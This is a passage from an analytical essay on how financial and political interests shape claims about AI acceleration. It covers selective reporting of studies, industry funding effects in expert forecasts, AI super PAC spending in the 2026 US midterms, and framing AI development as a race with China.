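1. Scientists who think B is probably better try it a fixed number of times. The others use A and learn nothing new about B.
2. The scientists share their results with some or all of their colleagues, and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule.
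3. Policy makers, who begin sceptical of B and run no studies, hear from some of the scientists and update in the same way.
4. A propagandist looks through all the scientists' results and passes on to the policy makers only those that make B look worse than A.

Nobody invented results or did a bad study, but under many conditions the scientists correctly concluded that B was better while the policy makers became almost certain that A was.

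A case with numbers shows how this happens. Suppose B succeeds 60% of the time and each study tries it on ten patients. The chance that a study has exactly *k* successes is:

10! ÷ [*k*! × (10 − *k*)!] × 0.6^*k* × 0.4^(10 − *k*)

Adding up the chances for each number of successes gives:

| Successes out of ten | How B looks compared with A | Share of honest studies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 4 | Worse | 17% |
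| 5 | The same | 20% |
| 6 to 10 | Better | 63% |

Out of 100 honest studies, a propagandist would have about 17 to share. Those 17 average 3.6 successes in ten patients, so anyone who saw only them would think B works 36% of the time.

It takes very few studies to persuade someone. Suppose a reader thinks B is equally likely to work 60% or 40% of the time. One study with four successes in ten trials lowers that reader's confidence in the 60% figure from 50% to 31%, and five such studies lower it to less than 2%.

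Hearing directly from scientists helps, because their results favour B on average. In this example, if all the scientists are testing B, a policy maker has to hear from about a quarter of them for the honest results to outweigh the selected ones, which means five scientists in a field of 20 but 24 in a field of 100. Weatherall and colleagues found that hiring more scientists can make things worse if policy makers still listen to the same small number, because the propagandist has more misleading results to choose from.

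Larger studies are a better defence. If each study had 100 patients, fewer than 2% would find that B worked less than half the time. For the same reason, a propagandist who pays for research can mislead most by splitting it into the smallest possible studies. A propagandist with enough money for 1,000 patients would run 1,000 studies of one patient each and publish only the ones in which B failed.

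Journalists can have a similar effect without meaning to. In another version of the model, a reporter passes on one result for each side in every round, and the policy makers accept B more slowly. Until 1987, American broadcasters had to balance their coverage of controversial subjects in roughly this way, and the tobacco industry used the rule to demand airtime for its research.

The policy makers in the model take every result at face value. Real people often suspect that an advocate has picked the evidence and discount it, so the model probably exaggerates how easily people are fooled. But a person who becomes suspicious of everyone also learns less from honest scientists.

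Measurements of AI acceleration resemble the small studies more than the large ones, because they are few, noisy and sensitive to method. Estimates of Anthropic's change of pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the assumptions. Someone could quote only the 1.1 to cast doubt, or only the 2.9 to cause alarm or attract investors, without saying anything false.

An AI developer can also select evidence more easily than the tobacco companies could, because it owns most of the data. It might track dozens of internal measures and publish the ones that rise fastest. Anthropic has published some unflattering results, including the system card that reported no sustained doubling of pace due to AI. This counts against the idea that it releases only impressive figures, but outsiders still cannot see what it leaves out.

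### Who gains from belief and who gains from doubt

The table lists what each group stands to gain and what one would predict if people simply followed their interests. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable models. Open-weight developers release models that anyone can download and run.

| Group | Gains if people believe AI is accelerating | Gains if people doubt it | Prediction |
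| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier developers | Investment, customers and recruits | Less pressure for regulation | Stress speed to investors and good control to regulators |
| Chip makers | Orders for more chips | Fewer limits on training and exports | Celebrate progress and dismiss the danger |
| Investors in AI | Higher valuations | Fewer rules for the companies they own | Welcome fast progress and oppose strict rules |
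| Open-weight developers | Interest in their own models | Less reason to restrict downloads | Play down the danger and the lead of closed models |
| Data-centre opponents | Greater public worry about jobs and electricity | A case that the buildings are unnecessary | Campaign on local costs, whatever they believe about acceleration |
| Safety groups | Donations, influence and support for rules | Very little | Publicise the higher estimates |

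In a July 2026 interview reported in Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington*, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, urged policy makers not to act on "science fiction". He called it "complete nonsense" that AI would end humanity or destroy half of American jobs. Nvidia supplies the companies whose progress worries people, and it had recently won approval to resume selling some AI chips to China. But Huang was disputing what AI would do to people and did not challenge any measurement of how fast it was improving, so his remarks are consistent with believing that AI is accelerating.

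Investors make a similar argument. Leading the Future is a political funding network started with venture-capital and OpenAI money. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, says its backers believe that AI brings abundance and that regulation protects incumbents and helps China. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, talks of "harnessing the benefits of AI for all Americans". People who expect abundance from AI have no obvious reason to deny that it is advancing quickly.

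Anthropic's statements fit only half of the prediction for frontier developers. The company told prospective shareholders that it might soon meet its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which could interest an investor. But its CEO, Dario Amodei, publicly called for the industry to slow down. A company that only wanted to avoid regulation would have reassured everyone instead.

Open-weight developers also have a stake in whether evidence of rapid AI progress is believed. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of building its Kimi model by distilling Anthropic's technology, which means training Kimi on the outputs of Anthropic's models. If politicians accept that rivals can copy a frontier model and release it, evidence of rapid progress at the frontier becomes an argument for restricting open models, and their developers would have a reason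 to question that evidence.

Opponents of data centres have not needed a position on acceleration. In South Carolina, the Democratic Senate candidate Annie Andrews called her Republican opponent "Data Center Darline", an attack that works whether AI research is speeding up or stalling. The question matters more to safety groups, but Brad Carson, a co-founder of the pro-regulation group Public First, celebrated the 2026 elections as "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", which is also about policy rather than acceleration.

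These statements are better evidence of which policies each group wants than of whether money shapes its beliefs. It is also hard to tell whether people's interests shape their beliefs, because people choose their work partly based on what they already think. Someone who expected AI to be dangerous might join a safety group, and someone who expected it to be profitable might invest in it. Their beliefs would then match their interests even though the beliefs came first.

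### Two readings of developers' warnings

When the head of an AI company warns that AI is becoming dangerously powerful, people can treat the warning as a statement against interest, meaning a claim that hurts the speaker if believed. Courts and ordinary listeners tend to give such claims more weight. Amodei's warnings could bring regulation of his own company, frighten its customers and delay its products.

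The other reading is that the warnings are good for business. Calling a model dangerous implies that it is powerful, which makes the company seem more valuable. Huang told Axios that some companies hope for "regulations to their advantage", and Axios adds that critics think the safety campaigns of Anthropic and OpenAI could entrench their market position. Large companies can afford lawyers, auditors and safety tests more easily than new ones can.

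The two readings differ in how likely the company would be to give the same warning if it were false. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that AI is speeding up its own development, and a 90% chance that the company would warn about it if it were. If a false warning would hurt the company, it might give one only 10% of the time, and hearing the warning should raise the reader's estimate to 79%. If the warning attracts investors, the company might give a false one 60% of the time, and the estimate should rise only to 39%.

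A company's warning also tends to combine several claims that affect its interests differently. Telling investors that AI is speeding up its research usually helps the company. Saying that this is dangerous may put off some customers, and asking governments to slow the company down could cost it a great deal. So a call for regulation can go against a company's interests without lending much support to the accompanying claim of acceleration. A sceptic can accept that Amodei sincerely wants a slowdown and still ask for independent measurements of acceleration.

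Anthropic's August 2026 risk report made a weaker claim about acceleration in public than in the unpublished version. That does not fit pure hype, since a company trying to impress people would have published the more dramatic claim. But Anthropic also had a reason for caution, because crossing its threshold for dramatic acceleration would trigger its own safety commitments. By early November it had made a bolder statement to prospective shareholders, who may have been a more receptive audience. However, three months had also passed, and companies that sell shares have to disclose risks.

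The rules an AI company supports are better evidence of its sincerity than its warnings are. According to *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*, tobacco companies promoted voluntary agreements they knew were ineffective, to prevent binding ones. Support for voluntary AI commitments is therefore weak evidence of sincerity, while support for binding rules is stronger evidence, especially if the rules let outsiders inspect the company.

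Gage describes the Anthropic-backed Public First network as wanting binding rules for frontier laboratories. Such rules would apply to Anthropic and its largest rivals, so they do not fit the simplest version of Huang's charge, that big companies use regulation to burden small ones. They could still favour Anthropic if it were better prepared than OpenAI. The evidence suggests that Anthropic does want regulation, but it does not show whether the company's main motive is safety, advantage or both.

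### The money in the 2026 midterms

Both sides of the debate over AI regulation spent heavily on the congressional elections of November 2026, mostly through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they act independently of candidates. Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, supports light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, jointly gave another $25 million. Public First, which started a few months later to oppose it, supports stricter rules. Both networks have separate arms for Democrats and Republicans and are generally enthusiastic about AI.

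Their largest fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, and that Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future helped defeat a prominent advocate of regulation but not his position.

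Reports of total spending differ widely. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) covers only spending in the primaries, while a syndicated report in NDTV Profit included Public First's own figure.

| Source | Amount | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sledge | $50.7 million | The two main networks, primaries only |
| Gage | $72.3 million | All AI-focused super PACs, from federal filings up to November 6 |
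| Stan | $79 million | AI super PACs in 68 House and Senate races, from an independent tracker |
| NDTV Profit | More than $117 million | At least $54 million by Leading the Future plus more than $63 million by Public First |

Sledge's total is lowest because it leaves out the general election. The trackers behind Gage's and Stan's totals use different lists of groups and races. Gage, for example, includes Guardrails Alliance, a populist group that aims to make AI money "politically toxic" and whose donors include AI workers and teachers' unions.

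The highest total is my sum of figures from two rival networks, which should not overlap. It probably covers more kinds of spending than the others. Federal filings on independent expenditures record money spent for or against federal candidates. They leave out overheads and spending on state races, such as the more than $2 million that Leading the Future spent on the Republican candidate for governor of Florida. Totals can differ even for a single race. Leading the Future's spending for Darline Graham in South Carolina is $3.2 million in the filings that Gage used, more than $4.1 million in NDTV Profit's report and $4.8 million in Stan's. More filings were due on December 3.

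Gage reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to a nonprofit linked to Public First. According to Sledge, Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the money on elections. The gift would therefore count toward a total of company donations to political groups but not toward a total of election advertising.

The results are just as easy to quote selectively. Leading the Future backed 48 candidates for Congress and 41 (85%) won, with two races still undecided when NDTV Profit's report appeared. But most of its candidates were running in safe seats. Gage counts three competitive general-election races that the network chose to contest, and it lost all three. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates won, mostly Democrats.

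The two populist groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, opposed a total of ten candidates in the general election, and all ten lost. Gage warns against crediting the groups for these losses, because most of their targets were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. The national swing also explains much of how the two larger networks' candidates fared.

Spending did not guarantee a candidate's agreement either. The Florida candidate won, then endorsed state AI regulation that Leading the Future's donors oppose. Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected to the campaign against Bores. In October, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

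AI spending was small compared with the more than $445 million that Elon Musk put into the same elections. The dispute was over who should regulate AI and how strictly, and the results are weak evidence of whether voters believe that AI is speeding up its own development.

### Do AI campaigns attack evidence or policy?

The documented AI campaigns contest policy. None described here has funded rival studies of acceleration, promoted a panel of dissenting experts or tried to discredit METR's measurements. The campaigns do use some of the tactics on Goldberg and Vandenberg's list, such as exaggerated language and efforts to influence government, but those are common in ordinary politics.

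The nearest case is a dispute over how Americans feel about AI rather than how fast it is improving. *Polling as Propaganda*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, attacked a Blue Rose Research survey on AI as a Democratic messaging exercise. Some of its objections were reasonable. The survey tested an advertisement claiming that AI would eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, which ITIF said had no credible basis. It also asked people to choose between helping workers and letting technology companies profit.

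The lack of a leaked memo is only weak reassurance. The tobacco industry's plans became public decades later, mostly through lawsuits. But AI acceleration is much less settled than the link between smoking and cancer was by 1969, so a critic who stresses the uncertainty may be right. A company would look more suspicious if it demanded near-certainty about acceleration from METR while accepting much weaker evidence that its own products were safe, or if its internal estimates contradicted its public doubts.

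The oil industry's history suggests when a campaign might shift from disputing policy to disputing evidence. In 1998, Walker's team complained that industry had "ceded the science and fought on the economic issues". Arguing about cost had made opponents of the Kyoto treaty look selfish, and the team thought that raising doubts about the science would put them in a stronger moral position. The team had also seen a survey in which 58% of respondents said they were more likely to oppose the treaty after hearing that some scientists doubted the evidence.

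The arguments about scientific uncertainty and cost overlapped. Geoffrey Supran told the Senate Budget Committee that Exxon had set out to emphasise scientific uncertainty as early as 1988–89, and that an internal memo in 1989 also recommended more emphasis on costs. Companies can use both arguments at once and rely more on whichever is working.

Opponents of AI regulation currently rely on an economic argument, that strict rules would reduce American innovation and help China. They have little reason to attack the evidence of acceleration while that argument works, especially when the evidence attracts investors. That could change if Congress moved towards a law that took effect once AI had measurably doubled the pace of research. Whether companies faced new restrictions would then depend on that measurement, and disputing it could be cheaper than complying.

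## Whether employers and funders predict what experts say about AI progress

People who distrust AI companies often distrust the experts those companies employ or fund. Research on tobacco and medicines gives them some reason to, because it has repeatedly found a funding effect, in which studies tend to reach conclusions that suit their funders. A few surveys have compared AI experts' forecasts by where the experts work, and the most relevant ones found very little difference.

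### The effect in tobacco and drug research

Barnes and Bero (1998), in *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, collected 106 review articles from 1980 to 1995. Review articles summarise existing studies, so their authors were drawing on a shared body of evidence. Even so, 39 concluded that passive smoking is not harmful, and authors with links to the tobacco industry wrote 29 of those. Two assessors rated the quality of each article without knowing who had written it or what Barnes and Bero were testing.

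After the researchers allowed for quality, peer review, topic and year, only the authors' affiliation predicted the conclusion. The odds of finding passive smoking harmless were 88.4 times as high for industry-affiliated authors (95% confidence interval 16.4 to 476.5). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so if an unaffiliated author had a 10% chance of reaching that conclusion, an affiliated one would have a 91% chance, or 65% at the bottom of the interval.

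The effect in drug research is much smaller. Cochrane's 2017 review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials in total, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. The results are risk ratios, which divide one probability by another. The last column shows what each ratio would mean if 50 of every 100 studies without industry sponsorship favoured the product.

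| What favoured the sponsor's product | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | Sponsored studies in favour, per 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Results on whether it works | 1.27 (1.17 to 1.37) | 64 |
| Overall conclusions | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) | 67 |

Odds ratios can make a modest difference look large. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with some industry funding. Results favored the sponsor's product in 92% of the trials funded only by industry and in 80% of those with mixed funding. The odds ratio is 2.9, but the risk ratio is about 1.15. The tobacco effect was still far larger than the effect in medicine, but comparing tobacco's odds ratio of 88.4 with medicine's risk ratio of 1.27 exaggerates the difference.

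### How honest researchers can produce it

Cochrane found that sponsored studies were no worse on most of the standard checks for bias, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments. They were better at blinding, which means keeping people unaware of who is getting which treatment. Lisa Bero, who worked on both the passive-smoking study and the Cochrane review, and her colleagues list other ways for a sponsor to influence a study in Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017). They include how the sponsor frames the question, designs the trial, and selects and describes the results. None of these requires anyone to invent data, and most have a counterpart in AI:

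- **The question.** A drug company can study the patients most likely to benefit. An AI company can measure coding, where its models are strong, instead of deciding which experiments are worth running.
- **The comparison.** A new drug looks better against a placebo than against the best existing treatment. A speed-up in AI progress looks larger against a slow period.
- **Publication.** A favourable result is more likely to be written up, and its authors may describe it generously.
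- **The job.** A researcher who already believes in a product is more likely to accept money to study it.

Some of the difference may not be bias. Companies have good reason to pay for large trials of drugs that did well in early tests, so more of their trials should succeed. But this can't explain why conclusions matched results less often in sponsored studies (risk ratio 0.83), since that mismatch lies in how authors described results that their readers could also see.

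### What surveys of AI experts have found

A funding effect is harder to measure for AI forecasts than for drug trials. Researchers can often pool trials of similar drugs, and most trials have a disclosed funder. Forecasts of AI progress depend heavily on how the question is asked. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading venues. The journal version, co-written by Korzekwa of the research group AI Impacts, gives 2047 as the year by which machines have a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task, and 2116 as the equivalent year for all occupations to become fully automatable. A machine that could do every task could do every job, yet the answers were 69 years apart. A company employee who answered one question and a professor who answered the other could therefore appear to disagree by decades because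 of the wording.

Forecasts also depend on where researchers look for experts. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018 and found that which conference people attended had a statistically significant effect on every forecast. Those at a meeting on human-level AI expected faster progress, and were more certain of it, than those at the two general conferences. This looks like selection, since people who think human-level AI is close have more reason to attend a meeting about it.

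The same problem affects the common comparison between academics and company leaders. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, 76% of the mostly academic respondents thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AI with human-level general ability. Several company leaders were predicting such AI within a few years. But company leaders are few and unusual, and they speak in public and partly to investors. A fair test must ask ordinary company staff and outsiders the same questions.

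The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects and scores predictions, has come closer to this with its monthly panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first three rounds, with 339 experts. It compares the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals on 14 questions, on topics such as driverless taxis, drug discovery and AI's performance in mathematics. Most questions covered several years, and many called for low, middle and high estimates, which made 68 forecasts. Comparing each of the six pairs of groups on every forecast gave 408 comparisons.

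Only 32 of the 408 comparisons (7.8%) were statistically significant. Murphy and colleagues conclude that the groups largely predict similar futures, which casts doubt on the popular idea that economists are sceptics and AI company employees are optimists. The experts disagreed widely, but their field of work did not explain the disagreement. The gap between experts and the public was much clearer. For example, the median expert expected AI to assist in 18% of American work hours by 2030, while the median member of the public expected 10%.

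Chance alone should produce about 20 significant results in 408 tests at the usual 5% threshold, so 32 is somewhat high. But the tests overlap. Six forecasts were about driverless taxis, for example, and one accidental difference between two groups could show up in all six. The count is therefore weak evidence of any real difference.

The panel could also have missed a real difference between groups. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that comparisons between small groups have less statistical power. If the 339 experts were split evenly into four groups, each would have about 85 people, and a difference of less than 15 percentage points on a yes-or-no question could easily be due to chance. An effect the size of the one Cochrane found in drug results, from 50 in 100 to 64 in 100, would be missed more than half the time. The "industry" group also includes people who don't work at frontier AI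 companies.

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. They compared forecasts by employees of the organisations that build frontier models with those of academic economists, policy researchers, the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and annual economic growth of 2.5%.

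Forecasts differed much less between the groups than within them, so we can infer little about someone's forecast from the fact that they work for an AI company. Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they expected highly capable AI to affect it differently, and less because they expected such AI at different times. But their questions were mostly about the economy, and a company's staff might agree with economists about growth while disagreeing about how much AI speeds up AI research.

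Both studies received money from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation that has paid for much of the work on AI risk. If that money had pushed the results towards alarm, we would expect the experts to look more worried about rapid progress than they did. Murphy and colleagues reported that most of their panel expected much slower progress than company leaders did.

They reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, but the survey had asked what share of the panel would choose that description in 2030. Someone sure of rapid progress might still expect many panellists to disagree. The pseudonymous writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, argued that many respondents had probably misunderstood the question. The institute has since corrected its description but says its main findings stand. The comparison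 of expert groups also used answers to 13 other questions, so it does not depend on this one.

### Selection, information and incentive

If a larger survey did find that company employees expect faster progress, there would be three plausible reasons, with very different implications for how much outsiders should trust the employees' forecasts. People who expect fast progress may be more likely to join these companies (selection). Employees may have seen unreleased models and internal results (information). Or shares, reputation and the wish to get on with colleagues may affect what employees believe or say (incentive).

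Selection alone can produce a large gap in expectations between researchers inside and outside frontier companies, even if nobody changes their mind or learns anything. Suppose half of 1,000 researchers expect fast progress. If 30% of these believers and 10% of the doubters join frontier companies, the companies hire 150 believers and 50 doubters. Then 75% of company researchers expect fast progress, compared with 44% of those outside, a gap of 31 points.

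To separate these explanations, researchers would need to survey the same people before they join a company, while they work there and after they leave.

| Explanation | Before joining | While employed | After leaving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selection | Already expects faster progress than people who stay outside | Little change | Little change |
| Information | Similar to people who stay outside | Changes after seeing internal results, and forecasts become more accurate | Keeps the view until the knowledge is out of date |
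| Incentive | Similar to people who stay outside | Moves towards what suits the company, especially in public | Moves back, especially after selling any shares |

Someone may join an AI company because they have just come to expect faster progress, and their change of view would then look like an effect of the job. Comparing people who joined with people who turned down an offer would help show whether the job itself changes views.

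The Forecasting Research Institute already has some of the data such a study needs. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040 twice, nine months apart. Experts raised their average rating by 0.20 points and superforecasters by 0.39, on a scale whose top level, 10, is an effect comparable to the rise of humans. If the institute also recorded who had changed jobs, it could check whether their forecasts changed more than other people's. Few of the 264 will have joined or left a frontier company in nine months, so the study would have to run for years or follow many more people.

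Researchers could also study people who have access to a company's information but own no shares in it. For example, most of the METR staff who assessed Anthropic concluded that its pace had roughly doubled, which suggests that people can reach a high estimate without a financial stake in the company. However, METR may depend on Anthropic's goodwill for future access, which would give its staff a different incentive.

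Anthropic's employees had no consensus on how much of the acceleration was due to AI, even though they have the same employer and many share a financial interest and much of the same internal information. So none of these factors can fully determine what they think.

Checking forecasts against results can also help show whether they reflect wishful thinking or good information. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted in late 2025 that the best model would score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. A new OpenAI model, GPT-5.2, reached 33% soon after the survey closed. This is one noisy result, since the set has only 15 problems and the model solved five. Still, a forecast of slower progress is not necessarily the unbiased one.

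Company leaders have also been wrong in the opposite direction. Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within six months, which one member of the expert panel called "a fantastic dud". An insider with better information should not have missed by so much, unless he was generalising too readily from his own company. We cannot tell from one failed prediction whether the cause was enthusiasm, a narrow view or the wish to impress investors.

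Fast forecasts are harder to explain by incentive alone because some come from superforecasters, whom the institute chooses for their record of accuracy, not for any connection with AI. In the spring of 2026, their median forecast was that a model would manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert forecast.

### The same test for academics, safety groups and sceptics

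Technology companies also fund academics, so academics are not a neutral comparison group. Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, compare this funding with the tobacco industry's funding of universities. They argue that companies use grants to look responsible, to influence events and decisions at universities, to shape research questions, and to find academics who are already receptive. They describe how funding could influence academics, which does not imply that funded academics forecast faster AI progress. If funding does have that effect, a survey comparing company staff with professors will understate it, because both groups have been influenced.

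Academics can have reasons to doubt fast progress too. A professor who has spent 20 years on a rival method would lose standing if large language models turned out to be enough. Most professors also can't see unreleased models, and some of the colleagues who expected the fastest progress have left for companies.

Safety organisations mostly attract staff who already worry about AI, since few people devote a career to a danger they think is remote. Their donors mostly share the concern. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) finds that the AI experts who know least about AI safety are also the least concerned about catastrophe. Reading the arguments may persuade people, or people who are already worried may be more likely to read them. The survey is also about danger, which is a separate question from whether AI progress is accelerating.

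Safety groups do not always promote the fastest forecasts, even though doing so would serve their interests. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, wrote in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* that it expected Anthropic's prediction to be proven clearly wrong by the middle of 2027. It still expected impressive systems, which might roughly double the speed of research engineering inside frontier companies. At METR, too, colleagues disagreed with Thomas Kwa's high estimate of how much coding agents add to a researcher's output.

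Professional sceptics can build an audience, sell books or attract investors for a competing approach. Yann LeCun, who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at effectively zero, was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, when he left to found a company that is developing an alternative to large language models. His company would look more valuable if language models stalled, so he now has a financial stake in doubting them. But he already doubted them while Meta was spending heavily on them, so the new stake can't have caused his scepticism. Selection better explains why his views match his interests, because he left to work on what he already believed in.

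A change of job can also affect what people say without affecting what they believe. When Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in 2023, he said he wanted to talk about AI's dangers without considering how that affected the company. Anonymous surveys would reduce this problem, and comparing their answers with the same people's public statements would show its size.

*Shrinking AGI timelines*, published by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that encourages people to work on AI risk, reviews forecasts from five kinds of experts and considers none especially reliable. No group's forecasts should therefore be the default. The review also finds that every group now expects AGI sooner than it did a few years ago. Because the groups have very different interests, this shared shift is easier to explain by what AI systems have since done than by anyone's funding.

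### Employees who argued against their own interest

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Many such employees own shares in their companies, and those shares could lose value if development slowed. If financial interest determined what employees say, very few would have signed.

The letter is good evidence that many insiders will publicly support something that could cost them money. It appeared two months before Amodei's public call for a slowdown, so the signatories weren't responding to it. The letter is weaker evidence of what the typical employee thinks, because the signatories chose themselves and their colleagues may have stayed silent out of disagreement, caution or lack of interest. Some signatories may also have had less to lose than it appears, since a slowdown that applied to every company could protect the companies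 now in the lead, and signing could earn respect among colleagues who worry about safety.

Since the letter is about policy, an employee's signature also tells us less about acceleration than an anonymous forecast from the same person would.

In September 2026, researchers from companies and universities published a joint paper on an intelligence explosion, a very rapid rise in AI's abilities as AI systems improve their successors. The paper shows that some researchers in both groups share views on the subject, so they do not simply divide into company researchers who promote the idea and academics who resist it. But co-authors usually choose one another because they already agree on a good deal, and they settle on wording that all of them can accept, so the paper does not show how common these views are in either group.

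## How rivalry with China shapes the reading of AI progress

Employees who ask AI companies to slow down face the objection that Chinese companies might keep going. This objection depends on race framing, which describes AI progress as a contest between states that one of them must win. Race framing also affects how people judge evidence of acceleration. Someone who fears that China will win has a reason to believe that AI is advancing quickly, but also a reason to reject claims that it is dangerous, because the obvious response to danger is to slow down.

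### How a technology becomes a matter of survival

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), the political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde described how leaders turn ordinary issues into emergencies. They called this securitization, which means presenting a matter as a threat to survival so that exceptional measures seem justified. It has four steps:

1. A speaker, usually someone with authority, warns of a threat.
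2. The speaker names something that the threat could destroy, such as the nation.
3. An audience accepts the warning.
4. Leaders take measures that people would normally resist, such as secrecy, emergency spending or the suspension of ordinary rules.

If the audience is not convinced, the speaker has only attempted securitization. The theory applies whether or not the threat is real, because people can ignore a real danger or mobilise against an imaginary one. Buzan and his co-authors generally preferred to keep issues in ordinary politics, because emergencies leave less room for argument. In an emergency, people who question the evidence can look disloyal, and governments have more reason to keep it secret.

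### Race framing from 2017 to 2026

In 2017, Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world, and China set a goal of leading by 2030. *Killer Apps* (2019), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes how common Putin's view then became in national capitals. By early 2018, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh were warning in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* that even without a real race, talk of one could encourage developers to cut corners on safety or make conflict more likely.

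The clearest attempt to make AI a national security issue came in November 2024 from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Its *Recommendations* include a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as people at all cognitive tasks. MeriTalk reported that this was the first of the commission's 32 recommendations. The commission also wanted multiyear contracts for AI companies and the Pentagon's highest priority rating for their supplies.

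The evidence for a Manhattan Project-style AGI program was thin. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes the commission's judgement that the United States and China were "neck and neck", with the leader depending on the technology. This judgement covered several technologies together and did not show that China was close to AGI or trying to build it.

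The commission only partly convinced its audience. The first recommendation in USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) was to create a new agency to enforce export controls and sanctions. President Trump compared his Genesis Mission, launched in November 2025, to the Manhattan Project, but its purpose was to use AI for scientific research.

Officials have more often used the race with China to argue for fewer rules. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, promised to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers". Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which quotes him, argues that framing AI as a race also weakens international agreements, reducing them to statements of principle.

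David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, made a similar argument at Davos in January 2026. *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'* (Bove, 2026) reports that he called the pessimistic view of AI a "self-inflicted injury" and feared that 1,200 different state laws could make America lose the race. In September, after Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and said only China was happy about what he called a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, according to posts carried by Business Today.

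Rivalry has also led to restrictions. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* says that the administration pressed Anthropic to disable two of its most capable models worldwide after a hacking incident linked to China. At other times, the administration has put trade first and loosened limits on selling advanced chips to China, even though officials talk about a race.

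### Belief in speed and doubt about danger

The table shows how three kinds of people might answer each of the three claims about acceleration.

| | AI progress is accelerating | The acceleration is dangerous | Governments should slow it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hawk | Yes, so America must hurry | Mainly if China gets ahead | No, because China would gain |
| Sceptic of the race | Possibly, but this doesn't show that China is racing | Yes, especially if countries race | Perhaps, since America has more time than hawks think |
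| Advocate of a verified slowdown | Yes, or it soon will be | Yes, whoever is ahead | Yes, if each country can check the other |

Evidence about who is ahead does little to change hawks' view that America should press on with AI, since they can cite either a close race or a large lead in support. The commission called for a huge programme because it saw the two countries as nearly level. Trump said that America was leading "by a lot" and should therefore not "kill the Golden Goose".

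A hawk can also accept that AI is dangerous and still oppose slowing it down. Suppose a hawk thinks China has a 50% chance of building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) first if America slows down, but a 20% chance if America races. If the hawk thinks China getting there first would be as bad as losing control of AI, racing looks worthwhile unless it adds more than 30 percentage points to the risk of losing control. If losing control is twice as bad, the limit falls to 15 points. Evidence that racing adds less risk than the limit would not change the hawk's policy, and Chinese officials could make the same calculation about America.

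Some hawks argue that racing can make AI safer. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that a healthy American lead would leave time for safety work at the critical moment. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that his argument assumes America would spend its lead on safety and China would not start a war to avoid losing. They think a race could end in three kinds of disaster: the rival wins, the two countries go to war, or people lose control of AI.

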